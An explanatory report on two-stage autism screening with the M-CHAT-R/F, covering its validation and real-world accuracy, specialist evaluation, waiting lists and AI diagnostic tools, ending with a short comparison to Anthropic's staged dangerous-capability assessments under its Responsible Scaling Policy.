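The M-CHAT-R/F descends from the Checklist for Autism in Toddlers (CHAT), which combined parents' answers with a clinician's observation of the child. According to *Autism screening at 18 months of age*, the CHAT identified only 38% of the children who had an autism diagnosis at a six-year follow-up. In 2001 Diana Robins and her colleagues published an American version, the M-CHAT, which dropped the observation and asked parents 23 questions. *Translation into Brazilian Portuguese and validation of the M-CHAT-R/F scale* describes the later revision, which cut the list to 20 questions, simplified the wording and added examples. The checklist was updated again in March 2025, and Bacopoulou, Dimitriou and colleagues (2026) tested that update in Greek in *Validation of the Updated (March 2025) Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers*.

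Parents of children aged 16 to 30 months answer 20 yes-or-no questions, which takes about five minutes. The questions cover communication, pretend play, repetitive movements and joint attention (sharing an interest with someone else, for example by pointing at a dog so that a parent will look). Most of the skills are easy for children this age. *Autism Screening in the First Year and Beyond* cites a general-population sample in which at least 75% of infants younger than 16 months already passed 14 of the 20 items.

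The score is the number of answers that point towards autism. Bradbury, Robins and colleagues (2020), in *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in High-Risk Younger Siblings*, describe what happens next:

| Score out of 20 | Risk | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Low | No follow-up |
| 3–7 | Medium | Interview; specialist evaluation if two or more at-risk answers remain |
| 8–20 | High | Specialist evaluation, with no need for an interview |

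The follow-up interview covers only the checklist answers that indicated risk. Robins (2008), in *Screening for autism spectrum disorders in primary care settings*, describes a flowchart script that prompts the interviewer to ask for specific examples of what the child does and how often. The interview takes 5 to 20 minutes, in person or by telephone, and the interviewer needs no formal training.

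Suppose a father gives four at-risk answers about his 20-month-old daughter, including that she never plays pretend. When asked what she does with her toys, he describes her feeding a doll from an empty spoon, so that answer no longer counts. If two more answers change, her score falls from 4 to 1 and she needs no referral. A boy who starts with a score of 11 would need ten answers to change to avoid a referral, so the clinic can skip the interview.

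Some evidence suggests that this shortcut doesn't waste specialists' time. *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* covers 11,190 children, of whom 46 scored in the high band. Twenty of those 46 (43%) had autism, compared with 31% of all the children who still had a positive result after an interview. The difference could be due to chance, but the high scorers were at least no less likely to have autism.

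### What the interview corrects

Many false positives on the checklist come from misunderstandings. A parent may misread a question, or hesitate over a skill the child shows only now and then. Robins counted a handwritten "sometimes" or "occasionally" as an at-risk answer. A short talk with the same parent can clear up these errors, whereas a specialist would need at least 90 minutes with the family at the Ontario rate.

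Bradbury and colleagues provide a check on this explanation by comparing ordinary families with families who had an older child with autism and so knew the signs. On average, ordinary parents who went through the interview had given 4.7 at-risk answers, of which 3.1 changed in the interview. The experienced parents had given 6.5, of which only 1.6 changed.

Ordinary families also waited longer for the interview, nearly three months on average compared with less than one, but the wait probably explains little of the difference. Although a toddler can learn to point in that time, scores in Robins's study fell by about three points whether the interview took place within a month or later.

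Family doctors and paediatricians can do the follow-up interview themselves. MDedge, a medical news site, reports on a 2016 study by Sturner and colleagues in which primary care providers used an online version during the visit. The providers did as well as trained staff from an autism centre, and the family didn't need another appointment or call.

The interview can only remove flags that the checklist raised. The interviewer doesn't return to questions that the child passed, so a child whose parent has noticed nothing unusual isn't checked further. An AI developer could copy this step by having staff read the transcripts behind a high score before calling in experts, but that would not reveal abilities that the test failed to bring out.

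### The validation studies

In *The Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers*, Kleinman, Robins and colleagues (2007) tested the checklist's original 23-question version on 3,793 children in New England. A child failed with at-risk answers to any three questions, or to two of six critical ones. The checklist flagged 385 children, 185 of them also failed the follow-up interview, and clinicians diagnosed autism in 137. The interview raised the positive predictive value from 0.36 to 0.74.

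Those figures are too favourable for an ordinary clinic. Services already had concerns about 484 of the children in the sample, and this high-risk group accounted for 117 of the 137 autism cases. Among the 3,309 children at routine check-ups, the checklist flagged 189. Of these, 31 still screened positive after the interview, and 20 of those had autism. The interview therefore raised the positive predictive value from 0.11 to 0.65. In the high-risk group, it rose only from 0.60 to 0.76. Flagged children in that group had about nine at-risk answers on average, compared with four or five at the check-ups, so correcting a few answers rarely changed the result.

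Even at 20 minutes each, the 189 interviews at the check-ups would take 63 hours. They spared specialists 158 evaluations, which would take 237 hours of a physician's time at 90 minutes each. That figure counts only one person per evaluation, but Kleinman and colleagues used three, a psychologist or paediatrician, a graduate student and a research assistant.

The interview seems to have cleared few children who had autism. The researchers followed up some of the children, including some from the 2001 study, at about age 4. By then, 76 of the children whom the checklist had flagged had an autism diagnosis. The interview had wrongly cleared 3 of them, and had correctly cleared 74 of the 125 without autism. The number wrongly cleared could be higher, because most children who passed the interview got only another checklist by post, not a full examination.

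Robins then screened 4,797 toddlers at routine check-ups in the Atlanta area. The checklist flagged 466 (9.7%). Her team interviewed 362 of their families, after which 61 children still screened positive. Of those, 37 had an evaluation, and 21 of the 37 had autism, for a positive predictive value of 0.57.

For the checklist alone, Robins gives a positive predictive value of 0.058 (21 of 362). This counts the 24 children who failed the interview but were never evaluated as not having autism. If autism was as common among them as among the 37 who were evaluated, there would have been about 35 cases, for a value of nearly 0.10. Under either assumption, adding the interview greatly increased the predictive value.

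Robins also asked the doctors to mark any child they suspected of having autism. They marked only 4 of the 21 children who had it, and the checklist and interview had flagged all four. Four other children had evaluations only because a doctor was worried, and none of them had autism.

*Validation of the modified checklist for Autism in toddlers, revised with follow-up* (2014) is the main test of the current 20-question version and covers 16,071 toddlers in Atlanta and Connecticut. Of the children who scored at least 3 on the checklist and at least 2 after the interview, 47.5% had autism and 94.6% had some developmental delay or concern. Bradbury and colleagues reanalysed data from the 15,848 children whose parents answered in English. The checklist flagged 7.1% of them, and 37% of the flagged children whose parents had the interview still screened positive.

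The table includes only children screened at routine check-ups. The last column shows how many children with autism the whole procedure found.

| Study | Children screened | Flagged by checklist | Predictive value, checklist alone | Predictive value after interview | Autism found per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleinman and colleagues | 3,309 | 5.7% | 0.11 | 0.65 | 60 |
| Robins | 4,797 | 9.7% | 0.06 | 0.57 | 44 |
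| Bradbury and colleagues | 15,848 | 7.1% | 0.14 | 0.49 | 65 |
| *Screening for Autism Spectrum Disorder in Toddlers* | 11,190 | 4.1% | 0.07 | 0.31 | 29 |

A child who turns out not to have autism may still need help. Of the 185 children who failed both steps in Kleinman and colleagues' study, only two had no diagnosis. Most of the others without autism had a language or general delay. The 94.6% figure from 2014 is a looser measure because "concern" includes symptoms too mild for any diagnosis.

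### What happened in ordinary clinics

In these studies, researchers scored the forms, telephoned the parents and arranged the evaluations. *Accuracy of Autism Screening in a Large Pediatric Network* (Guthrie, Wallis and colleagues, 2019) examined what happened when a hospital network made the original M-CHAT and its interview part of routine care. The study included all 25,999 children who had a check-up at a Children's Hospital of Philadelphia clinic between 16 and 26 months of age after electronic screening began there. Parents of 91% of the children completed the checklist. The researchers used health records to follow the children, flagged or not, until they were between 4 and 8 years old.

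By then, 2.2% of the children had an autism diagnosis. The screen's sensitivity was 38.8% and its positive predictive value was 14.6%. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) gives a specificity of 94.9% in its summary of the study.

At those rates, 220 of every 10,000 children have autism. The screen flags about 85 of them and misses the other 135. It also flags about 500 children without autism. A negative result is correct 98.6% of the time, mostly because autism is rare.

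Children who screened positive got their diagnosis about seven months earlier than those the screen missed. The AAFP points out that nobody knows whether the earlier diagnosis led to earlier treatment or better outcomes.

A predictive value of 14.6% is close to what the validation studies found for the checklist without the interview. Skipped interviews are a likely reason. *Primary care autism screening and later autism diagnosis* (Carbone, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) examined records from 20 clinics in another health system and found that providers "routinely omitted" the interview. According to Physician's Weekly, only one physician said that their practice gave it at all. In those clinics, the checklist had a sensitivity of 33.1% and a positive predictive value of 17.8%.

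Restoring the interview would not fix the low sensitivity in the clinics that Carbone and colleagues studied, because skipping it should have left more children with a positive result. The researchers expected the checklist alone to flag 7.4% of children, but only 2.7% had a positive result, so something else was wrong.

Doctors also failed to act on many flags. Kurmashev and Karaieva (2026) collect the evidence in *Failure points in the early autism identification pathway*. In one large primary care study, 40.2% of children with a positive screen received at least one of the recommended referrals and only 3.7% received all of them. In another, doctors referred 31% of children who had failed an autism screen to a specialist, though 18% of the children later had an autism diagnosis and 59% had another neurodevelopmental diagnosis. Doctors who know that most flags are false may prefer to wait,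 and a reliable interview would give them less reason to.

Guthrie and colleagues found that the screen had lower specificity and positive predictive value among children of colour and children from poorer households. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's account of the study reports that the 9% of children who went unscreened were disproportionately from minority, non-English-speaking and low-income families. Children from these families who were screened were more likely to have a false positive result. If misunderstood questions are part of the cause, skipping the follow-up interview would harm these families most.

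For girls, the positive predictive value was only 7.7%. This value tends to be lower where fewer children have a diagnosis, and far fewer girls than boys do. But lower prevalence can't explain the result for children of colour and children from poorer families, because specificity was also lower in these groups, meaning the test wrongly flagged a larger share of the children without autism.

### Why the early studies did not show the missed cases

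Kleinman and colleagues estimated that the M-CHAT detected as many as 91% of children with autism, while Guthrie and colleagues measured 39%. Most of the gap comes from verification bias, since the early researchers examined very few children who had passed the screen.

Kleinman and colleagues looked for cases the first screening had missed. They sent parents the same checklist again when the children were about 4, asked about any referrals since the first screening, and evaluated the children who now raised a concern. They found 80 children with autism, 7 of whom had passed the first screening, so it had caught 73 of the 80, or 91%. They called that figure an upper bound. Only 57% of the eligible families completed the second round, and a child with autism who passed the checklist once could pass it again for the same reason.

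The 2014 validation has a similar gap. In the English-speaking group, researchers evaluated 43 children who had passed the M-CHAT-R/F but raised a concern in some other way, and 17 had autism. The procedure had found about 100 cases, so these 17 missed cases put its sensitivity at about 85% at most. The researchers did not evaluate the more than 14,000 other children who passed.

The number of cases found could have been a sign that the screening was missing children, but only with a good estimate of how common autism is. In 2008 Robins compared her 44 cases per 10,000 with published estimates of 60 to 116, and suggested that families who dropped out might explain the shortfall. In Philadelphia, the records eventually showed about 220 per 10,000. If autism was equally common among the children in the 2014 validation, the 65 per 10,000 found there would mean a sensitivity of only 30%.

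This comparison is rough because the populations differ. Some children whom the Philadelphia clinics diagnosed by age 8 may have shown few signs as toddlers. Kleinman and colleagues cite estimates that about 30% of children with autism develop normally at first, then stop progressing or lose skills. A parent of such a child could answer every question correctly at 18 months and still get a negative result.

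Health records leave out children whose difficulties no doctor has recognised, as they did in the Toronto study of the Infant Toddler Checklist. The Philadelphia doctors, unlike those in Toronto, could also see the screening results, so they may have looked harder for autism in flagged children. Both problems would tend to make the screen look more sensitive than it was.

The missed children may be less severely affected on average. At age 4, the seven whom Kleinman and colleagues found scored higher than the children the screening had caught on communication (74 against 63) and daily living skills (71 against 58), where the population average is 100. The two groups did not differ measurably in the severity of their autism symptoms. Seven children are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, missing a child does less harm on average than the caught cases would suggest.

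### Screening more than once

Kleinman and colleagues screened children a second time only for research, but the American schedule includes routine screening at both 18 and 24 months. In Philadelphia, combining repeated screens raised sensitivity from 38.8% to 49.6% and lowered specificity from 94.9% to 93.7%, according to *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data*. If every child had taken two equally sensitive screens with independent errors, sensitivity would have reached about 63%. Some children had only one screen, but the result is also consistent with the same autistic children tending to pass both times.

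Changing the method and waiting longer may identify more children with autism. Kurmashev and Karaieva describe an Australian programme of repeated developmental surveillance with 13,511 children. Checks between 12 and 24 months identified 61.5% of those with autism, and adding a preschool check at 42 months raised the estimate to 96.1%. However, children identified only at the later check are already three and a half.

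Parikh and Ozonoff (2023), in *Single and Repeat Screening with the Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers-Revised*, avoided verification bias by evaluating every child at 18, 24 and 36 months, whatever the checklist result. They studied 135 toddlers with a raised likelihood of autism, of whom 60 were screened once and 75 twice. Sensitivity and specificity were between 75% and 95%, far better than in Philadelphia, which shows that the checklist can work well in some groups. But the families had an older child with autism, and such parents report signs more accurately.

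Results are less encouraging among children in general. *Early Prediction of Autistic Spectrum Disorder Using Developmental Surveillance Data* cites a study of 54,463 children in which the original checklist had a sensitivity of 31.2% and the revised questions 27.6%. The revision may produce fewer false positives without finding more children with autism. *Modified Checklist for Autism in Toddlers in a Neonatal High-Risk Population* reports a sensitivity of 62.4% among children who were at high medical risk as newborns, such as those born extremely early.

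Estimates of the test's accuracy vary in recent reviews. Kurmashev and Karaieva summarise a 2026 systematic review by Tsen and colleagues of six studies with 12,633 children. Sensitivity varied widely, the positive predictive value was consistently low, and the test did worse outside the recommended ages of 16 to 30 months. They also cite Australian research on children from many cultural backgrounds, in which adding the M-CHAT-R/F to questionnaires such as PEDS and the ASQ-3 did not significantly improve detection. Only 165 children had complete data for that comparison, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

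### Adding an observation of the child

Both steps of the M-CHAT-R/F rely on the same parent's answers. The Screening Tool for Autism in Two-Year-Olds (STAT) could add independent evidence before a full evaluation, because a clinician interacts with the child and rates what the child does. Kleinman and colleagues suggest using it, or the clinician's own assessment, for children with borderline scores. They also describe a Chinese version of the checklist whose developers recommended that a clinician observe each child flagged by the parents' answers.

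The 2014 validation provides a small test of whether observation adds anything. Researchers evaluated 20 children who had passed the M-CHAT-R/F but failed the STAT, and six had autism. The STAT therefore found cases that the parents' answers had missed, with about three evaluations for each case found. Bradbury and colleagues also cite a study of younger siblings of children with autism in which 68% of those who failed the STAT had autism.

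Those children took the STAT alongside the checklist. It would have a different effect as a further tier, given only to children still flagged after the interview. Of 1,000 such children, 488 would have autism, based on the predictive value that Bradbury and colleagues found. If the STAT had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in this group, which are invented figures, it would refer 439 children with autism and 102 without it to the specialists. Evaluations would fall from 1,000 to 541, and 81% of them would end in an autism diagnosis, but 49 children with autism would not be referred.

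The saving is also smaller than it looks, because nearly all the children who remain flagged after an interview have some delay or concern. Most of the 410 without autism whom the STAT screened out would therefore still need help with something else. A third tier makes more sense for deciding which specialist a child should see first than for sending the family home.

A second step given only to children who fail the checklist can't improve sensitivity much. In Philadelphia, most of the children with autism passed the checklist. To find them, a clinic would have to observe children who had passed, which would be far more expensive.

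### The task force and its critics

In *Autism Spectrum Disorder in Young Children* (2016), the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) reported insufficient evidence on autism screening for children aged 18 to 30 months whose parents and doctors have no concerns about autism. It stressed in a bulletin that it was not recommending against screening.

Contemporary Pediatrics' *Uncertainty about autism screening efficacy* reports that a draft the year before had angered many people who work on autism. The draft seemed to contradict the American Academy of Pediatrics, which told doctors to screen every toddler. The task force kept its conclusion despite what Healio's *USPSTF* (2016) calls widespread criticism.

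The disagreement is mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. In 2008, Robins argued against British researchers who opposed universal screening, saying that waiting for unequivocal evidence would be "a tremendous clinical disservice". She wrote that complete follow-up takes years, and that even a far from perfect test is worth using if it finds some children earlier than ordinary practice does. After finding that the checklist missed most cases in Philadelphia, Guthrie still advised paediatricians to keep using it, and to take any concern seriously even when a child passes.

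The argument is strong on detection, since the doctors in Robins's study had suspected only 4 of the 21 children with autism. It is weaker on benefit because of the Canadian objection that children found only by screening may have milder autism than those in treatment trials. Kleinman and colleagues offer some evidence against this, since the children with autism they found at routine check-ups were as severely affected on every measure as those from the high-risk group. But they found only 20 such children, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

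Grigore and colleagues updated the evidence in 2024 and again found it inconclusive, according to Kurmashev and Karaieva. Many of the accuracy studies lost track of families or did not follow up the children who passed. Kurmashev and Karaieva also caution that uncertainty about universal screening does not prove that screening has no value.

The USPSTF began its own update years ago. In its research plan (2021), it asks whether screening toddlers leads to earlier diagnosis and treatment and improves their development and quality of life. It also asks about harms, including stigma, distress, false reassurance and time taken from other care. For the questions about the benefits and harms of screening, the task force excludes studies limited to children with known risk factors because it wants to know what happens when doctors screen everyone.

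The update is still listed as in progress, and the 2016 statement stands. On 19 and 20 November 2026, the task force held its first meeting on recommendations since March 2025, after cancelled meetings, firings and staff losses (AcademyHealth, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, 2026). It was also the first meeting with eight new members, whose appointment the US health department announced in September (*Secretary Kennedy Announces New Appointments to U.S. Preventive Services Task Force*, 2026). The draft recommendations on the agenda covered cervical cancer, alcohol use and perinatal depression.

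## Specialist evaluation, its cost and its waiting lists

After a positive screen, parents know only that someone should examine their child more closely. In the United States that person may be a developmental paediatrician, a child neurologist or a psychologist, often working with speech or occupational therapists. Lipkin and Macias want the evaluation to identify every disorder the child has. A child with autism may also have an intellectual disability or an anxiety disorder, and each may need its own treatment.

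### What the specialists do

Many specialists assess suspected autism with the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule, second edition (ADOS-2). An examiner plays and talks with the child, sets up situations that would normally prompt a social response, and scores what the child does. The test has five versions, called modules, for different ages and levels of speech. The final score places the child in one of three categories: autism, autism spectrum or non-spectrum.

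The Autism Diagnostic Interview-Revised (ADI-R) is an interview with a parent about the child's behaviour now and in earlier years. According to *Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025), the observation takes 60 to 90 minutes or longer, and the interview takes 2 to 2½ hours including scoring. Examiners need formal training for both and regular practice to keep their scoring consistent.

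Specialists may add a developmental test such as the Bayley scales to help tell whether a toddler who rarely speaks has a specific social difficulty or is behind in most things. In a Boston research clinic, Golden, Sideridis and colleagues combined the observation and the parent interview with tests of thinking and language and a second interview, about everyday skills (*Sensitivity and Specificity of Common Autism Diagnostic Instruments for Early School-Aged Children*, 2026). Doctors also check the child's hearing and may order genetic tests to look for a cause.

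The clinician makes the diagnosis by weighing all the evidence, not a single score, against the written criteria in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual. Researchers call the result a best-estimate diagnosis. The clinician's experience also matters. According to *Clinical correlates of diagnostic certainty in children and youths with Autistic Disorder*, clinicians interpret the criteria through implicit knowledge of how autism looks, and earlier research found only modest correlations between their certainty and the number of symptoms a child has.

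The two autism instruments together take three to four hours, but many clinics do less. *Integration of an FDA-Authorized Digital Autism Diagnostic Tool* (Resnik, Lane and Turnacioglu, 2026) describes an evaluation at Children's National Hospital in Washington that takes a developmental paediatrician about an hour. It consists of an interview, a review of the child's history and records, direct observation, and any further tests the doctor considers necessary.

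One-hour evaluations of the 1,160 flagged children in the first section's invented example would take 1,160 hours, and administering the two instruments alone would take 3,480 to 4,640 hours. At Ontario's physician fee, the consultations would cost about CAD$466,000, or about CAD$2,900 for each of the 162 children correctly diagnosed.

### How often the specialists are right

Golden and colleagues compared each instrument with the best-estimate diagnosis in about 210 children aged 5 to 7.

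| What counts as a positive result | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| ADOS-2, "autism" or "autism spectrum" | 96.2% | 97.5% |
| ADOS-2, "autism" only | 82.0% | 100% |
| ADI-R parent interview | 78.6% | 83.5% |
| Either the ADOS-2 (wider rule) or the ADI-R | 100% | 81.0% |
| Both the ADOS-2 (wider rule) and the ADI-R | 74.8% | 100% |

The last row follows the rule for tests in series. Multiplying the two sensitivities gives 75.6%, close to the 74.8% that the researchers measured.

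These figures overstate the instruments' accuracy, because the psychologist who made the best-estimate diagnosis had already seen the results of both. An examiner's mistake on the ADOS-2 could therefore lead to the same mistake in the diagnosis and be counted as agreement. Autism has no blood test or scan that could serve as an independent check.

Accuracy is lower in ordinary clinics. *Module-specific diagnostic accuracy of ADOS-2 in real-world clinical referral populations* (Kılıncel, Bulut and colleagues, 2026) pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 74%. The toddler module did better, at 92% and 88%, but that estimate is based on only two studies with 412 participants. In a psychiatric inpatient unit for 9- to 18-year-olds, every figure fell between 55% and 60%, barely better than chance. Many of the conditions that bring a teenager into such a unit can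 look like autism to an examiner.

Suppose specialists evaluated 1,000 children who were still flagged after the M-CHAT-R/F interview, 488 of whom had autism, and relied on the toddler module alone. They would correctly identify 449 of the children with autism, miss the other 39, and wrongly diagnose 61 children who did not have it. The second stage is much more accurate than the questionnaire, but its errors are still common enough to matter.

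Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Concordance of Diagnosis of Autism Spectrum Disorder*, paediatricians and a multidisciplinary team each assessed the same 106 children for autism and agreed on 76% of them. Given how often each diagnosed autism, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.50, which means they achieved about half of the possible improvement on chance.

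The paediatricians missed 18 of the 72 children whom the team considered autistic. They would have told 8 of those 18 families that the child did not have autism, and sent 7 to a subspecialist. Low confidence was a useful warning of a missed case, since they gave the top certainty rating to only 1 of the 18 they missed, compared with 24 of the 54 they got right.

The team was often unsure as well. It gave its top certainty rating to 49 of the 72 children it diagnosed with autism but to only 3 of the 34 it cleared. In the trials of an eye-tracking device described in Innolitics' *EarliPoint Assessment* (2026), experts were uncertain about 252 of 1,064 diagnoses, or 24%. The same document cites earlier research in which clinicians were less than fully certain in 30% and 40% of cases.

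### Whether a toddler's diagnosis lasts

Another way to check the specialists is to have them examine the same children again later. Pierce, Gazestani and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Stability of the Early Autism Spectrum Disorder Phenotype*, did this with 1,269 toddlers in San Diego. About three-quarters came through a screening programme at routine check-ups. Experienced psychologists first saw the toddlers at a median age of about 18 months and last saw them at about 3 years.

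Of the 400 children whom the psychologists first diagnosed with autism, 336 (84%) kept the diagnosis. Most of the other 64 still had some autistic features or another difficulty, and only 7 were developing typically. Only half of the diagnoses made at 12 to 13 months lasted, compared with 79% of those made at 14 months.

Misses were more common than false diagnoses. By the last visit, 441 children had an autism diagnosis, but the psychologists had not diagnosed 105 of them at the first evaluation. Measured against the final diagnosis, the first evaluation had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 92%. In the invented example, lowering the specialists' sensitivity from 90% to 76% reduces the whole two-stage procedure's sensitivity from 81% to 69%.

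Those 105 children had milder difficulties at the first visit than the other autistic children, though they already scored well below typically developing toddlers. They also complicate the predictive values in the previous section, because if a checklist flags such a child and the specialists do not diagnose autism, researchers record a false alarm even though the checklist was right.

The 84% figure may be too high, because the psychologists knew each child's earlier diagnosis when they made the next one. *One-Year Follow-Up Diagnostic Stability of Autism Spectrum Disorder Diagnosis* reports less stability. Of the 147 children in that study, all diagnosed between 18 and 48 months, 25% no longer met the criteria a year later.

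*Persistence of Autism Spectrum Disorder From Early Childhood Through School Age* (2023) followed children for longer. Golden and colleagues later compared the instruments in the same Boston children, all of whom had a clinical diagnosis of autism before age 3. Of the 213 children, 79 (37%) no longer met the criteria at ages 5 to 7. The group was mostly white and affluent, so the rate may differ elsewhere, according to The Transmitter's *Journal club*.

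A changed diagnosis doesn't prove that the first one was wrong. Some children gain skills as they grow, perhaps with the help of treatment, and signs of autism can become clearer with age. Researchers can't fully separate these changes from specialists' errors. In both cases, the practical advice is to examine the child again periodically, as Elizabeth Harstad, who led the Boston study, recommends in Boston Children's Hospital's *Toddlers diagnosed with autism should be reevaluated over time*.

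### The queue

Families often wait many months for this imperfect evaluation. *AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* cites a 2025 survey of American autism centres in which nearly two-thirds had waits of more than four months, and about 15% had waits of over a year or had closed their waiting lists. Resnik and colleagues report that the wait at Children's National was over 12 months in 2025. In Missouri, the median wait for a first appointment for children under 5 rose from 143 days in the 2022 fiscal year to 217 days in 2023, according to figures collected by Sohl and colleagues.

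British families face similar delays. *How can we improve the timeliness and quality of diagnostic assessment* reports a median wait of nine months for a first assessment in 2023 and that reaching a conclusion may take more than a year. *Waiting Times and Influencing Factors in Children and Adults*, another national study that also covers conditions such as ADHD, reports a median wait of 525 days for children. Only 20% of children's cases met the 252-day target.

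Clinics cannot quickly hire enough specialists to clear their waiting lists. *Policies for Individuals With Autism* cites a 2017 estimate of about 800 developmental paediatricians in the United States, with only 31 doctors entering the field each year. In the United Kingdom, referrals for autism assessment have risen fivefold since 2019.

The number of specialists therefore limits how far a clinic can usefully lower its cut-off. For the two cut-offs from the first section, suppose that 10,000 children take the questionnaire each year and the specialists can evaluate 1,200 of them, in order of referral.

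| First year | Original cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Children referred | 1,160 | 2,646 |
| Children evaluated | 1,160 | 1,200 |
| Children still waiting at the end of the year | 0 | 1,446 |
| Wait for a child referred at that point | None | About 14 months |
| Affected children evaluated | 180 | 89 |
| Affected children correctly diagnosed | 162 | 80 |

The lower cut-off makes the questionnaire more sensitive but halves the number of children whom the specialists correctly diagnose that year, because the specialists are as busy as before but fewer of the children they see have a disorder. After a second year, the wait would be about 29 months. The cost formula in the first section leaves out these effects because it uses a fixed price for each evaluation and assumes that an appointment is always available.

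The clinic can avoid most of the damage by seeing children with the most worrying scores first. It would then evaluate the same 1,160 children as under the original cut-off, with room for 40 more. But the other 1,446 would wait indefinitely, so the clinic would gain very little by flagging them.

### Children who never arrive

Some flagged children never join the waiting list, and others drop off it. Lipkin and Macias warn that in some health systems only a minority of the families doctors refer to early-intervention programmes connect with them, complete an evaluation and receive services. They tell practices to track each referral until the family has been seen.

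Losses at successive steps multiply. If a clinic combined the 31% referral rate from the previous section with the 61% attendance in Robins's study, specialists would see 19% of flagged children. In the invented example, they would find about 30 of the 200 affected children instead of 162, even though neither test had become less accurate. Such a clinic would gain far more from a staff member who phones families than from a better questionnaire.

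### Help before a diagnosis

Under American guidance, doctors should refer a child with a concerning screen to an early intervention programme at the same time as they arrange the specialist evaluation, so that the wait does not delay treatment. The programme does not require a diagnosis. Koopman and colleagues give family doctors similar advice. The programme's staff can assess the child and begin some services while the family waits for a specialist. The child still needs the medical evaluation, because the programme's assessment may not address particular medical risks.

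*AI-Enabled Technologies and Biomarker Analysis for the Early Identification of Autism* cites research in which children who began autism treatment at 18 months did better than those who began at 27 months. With a 12-month wait, a child flagged at 18 months wouldn't see a specialist until 30 months, and a child flagged at 24 months would be turning 3 and about to leave early intervention.

If the screening flag was wrong, as often happens, the family has worried and given up time for an unnecessary assessment, and perhaps for some therapy. But parents can stop speech therapy at any time, and it may still help a child who has a delay other than autism.

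Starting early intervention as soon as a child is flagged, before the specialist evaluation, mainly burdens other families who need the same staff. If the intervention programme has its own waiting list, the child only waits there instead. If it has room, starting early seems clearly better than waiting a year for an evaluation, especially since the specialists may still be uncertain. An AI developer could likewise add safeguards to a flagged model before its experts have finished testing it, if the safeguards are easy to remove.

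### Shortening the queue

Training primary care clinicians to diagnose the clearer cases is one way to add capacity. Sohl and colleagues estimate that these clinicians make fewer than 1% of American autism diagnoses. They describe a Missouri programme, ECHO Autism, in which clinicians take a two-day course in the STAT, show that they can score it reliably, and join 90-minute case discussions twice a month. Kılıncel and colleagues report on a statewide programme elsewhere in which primary care diagnoses matched experts' diagnoses in 78% of cases, about the same as for the paediatricians above.

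Software may help such doctors. Canvas Dx, made by Cognoa, uses an algorithm to turn a parent's questionnaire, a clinician's questionnaire and an analyst's ratings of two home videos into a positive, negative or indeterminate result. Seven clinicians from the Missouri programme used it with 80 children, in place of the STAT. On average, they reached an autism diagnosis 39 days after the child joined the study, while waits at nearby specialist centres were 180 to 264 days.

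That comparison doesn't show how much time the software itself saved. The clinicians already knew how to diagnose autism, and the study had no group of similar clinicians working without the software, so their training may explain most of the difference. Every definite result from the software agreed with the final diagnosis, but the clinicians had seen the result before they made that diagnosis. Cognoa sponsored the study.

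The eye-tracking device EarliPoint measures where a child looks while watching videos of social scenes. On 5 March 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it for children from 16 months up to their eighth birthday, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026). The device was previously for children of 16 to 30 months. The new version labels scores just above the autism cut-off as borderline, with advice to seek further assessment.

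Both tools leave some children without an answer.

| Tool and setting | Children | No definite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canvas Dx, trial before FDA authorisation | 425 | 68% |
| Canvas Dx, trained primary care clinicians | 80 | 48% |
| Canvas Dx, specialist clinic at Children's National | 28 | 21% |
| EarliPoint, two trials combined | 812 | 17% |

The first row comes from the trial in *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022). The Transmitter's *Green light for diagnostic autism app raises questions, concerns* reports that 91% of the children with inconclusive results had a neurodevelopmental condition other than autism. These children are the hardest to diagnose, so the specialists' queue may become shorter while the average evaluation takes longer.

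Leaving out uncertain cases also makes a tool look more accurate. EarliPoint's sensitivity is 80% among children with a definite result, but it falls to 69% if borderline results count as negative. Both figures exclude the 252 children about whom the experts were unsure. Of all 1,064 children in the trials, 546 (about half) received a definite result that matched a confident expert diagnosis.

The FDA allows both products only as aids to a clinician. Albitar, Ulisse and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Mental Health*, caution against treating authorisation, which is permission to sell a product, as evidence that it works well in practice. EarliPoint took a route in which a maker can often succeed by showing that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company used an earlier version of EarliPoint as the comparison, but also submitted new trial data for the older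 children.

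## Anthropic's preliminary and comprehensive assessments, 2024 to 2026

Expert time is scarce at AI companies too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a policy in 2023 that called for full tests of dangerous capabilities every three months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), this schedule led staff to test often at the expense of testing well. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months and set out two stages, a quick preliminary assessment and a slower comprehensive one. It kept this arrangement until February 2026.

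Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version with two stages. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every model at the time had to meet ASL-2, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it crossed certain capability thresholds. One was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

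### When a full test was due

In the preliminary assessment, staff checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. Either of two changes was enough:

- The model had gained at least fourfold in effective compute, a measure that combines training computation with improvements in algorithms, on automated tests in risk-relevant domains.
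- Six months' worth of progress in finetuning (further training of an existing model) and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

If neither condition applied, the model needed no further testing. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a full assessment, much as a doctor's concern justifies a screen outside the usual schedule.

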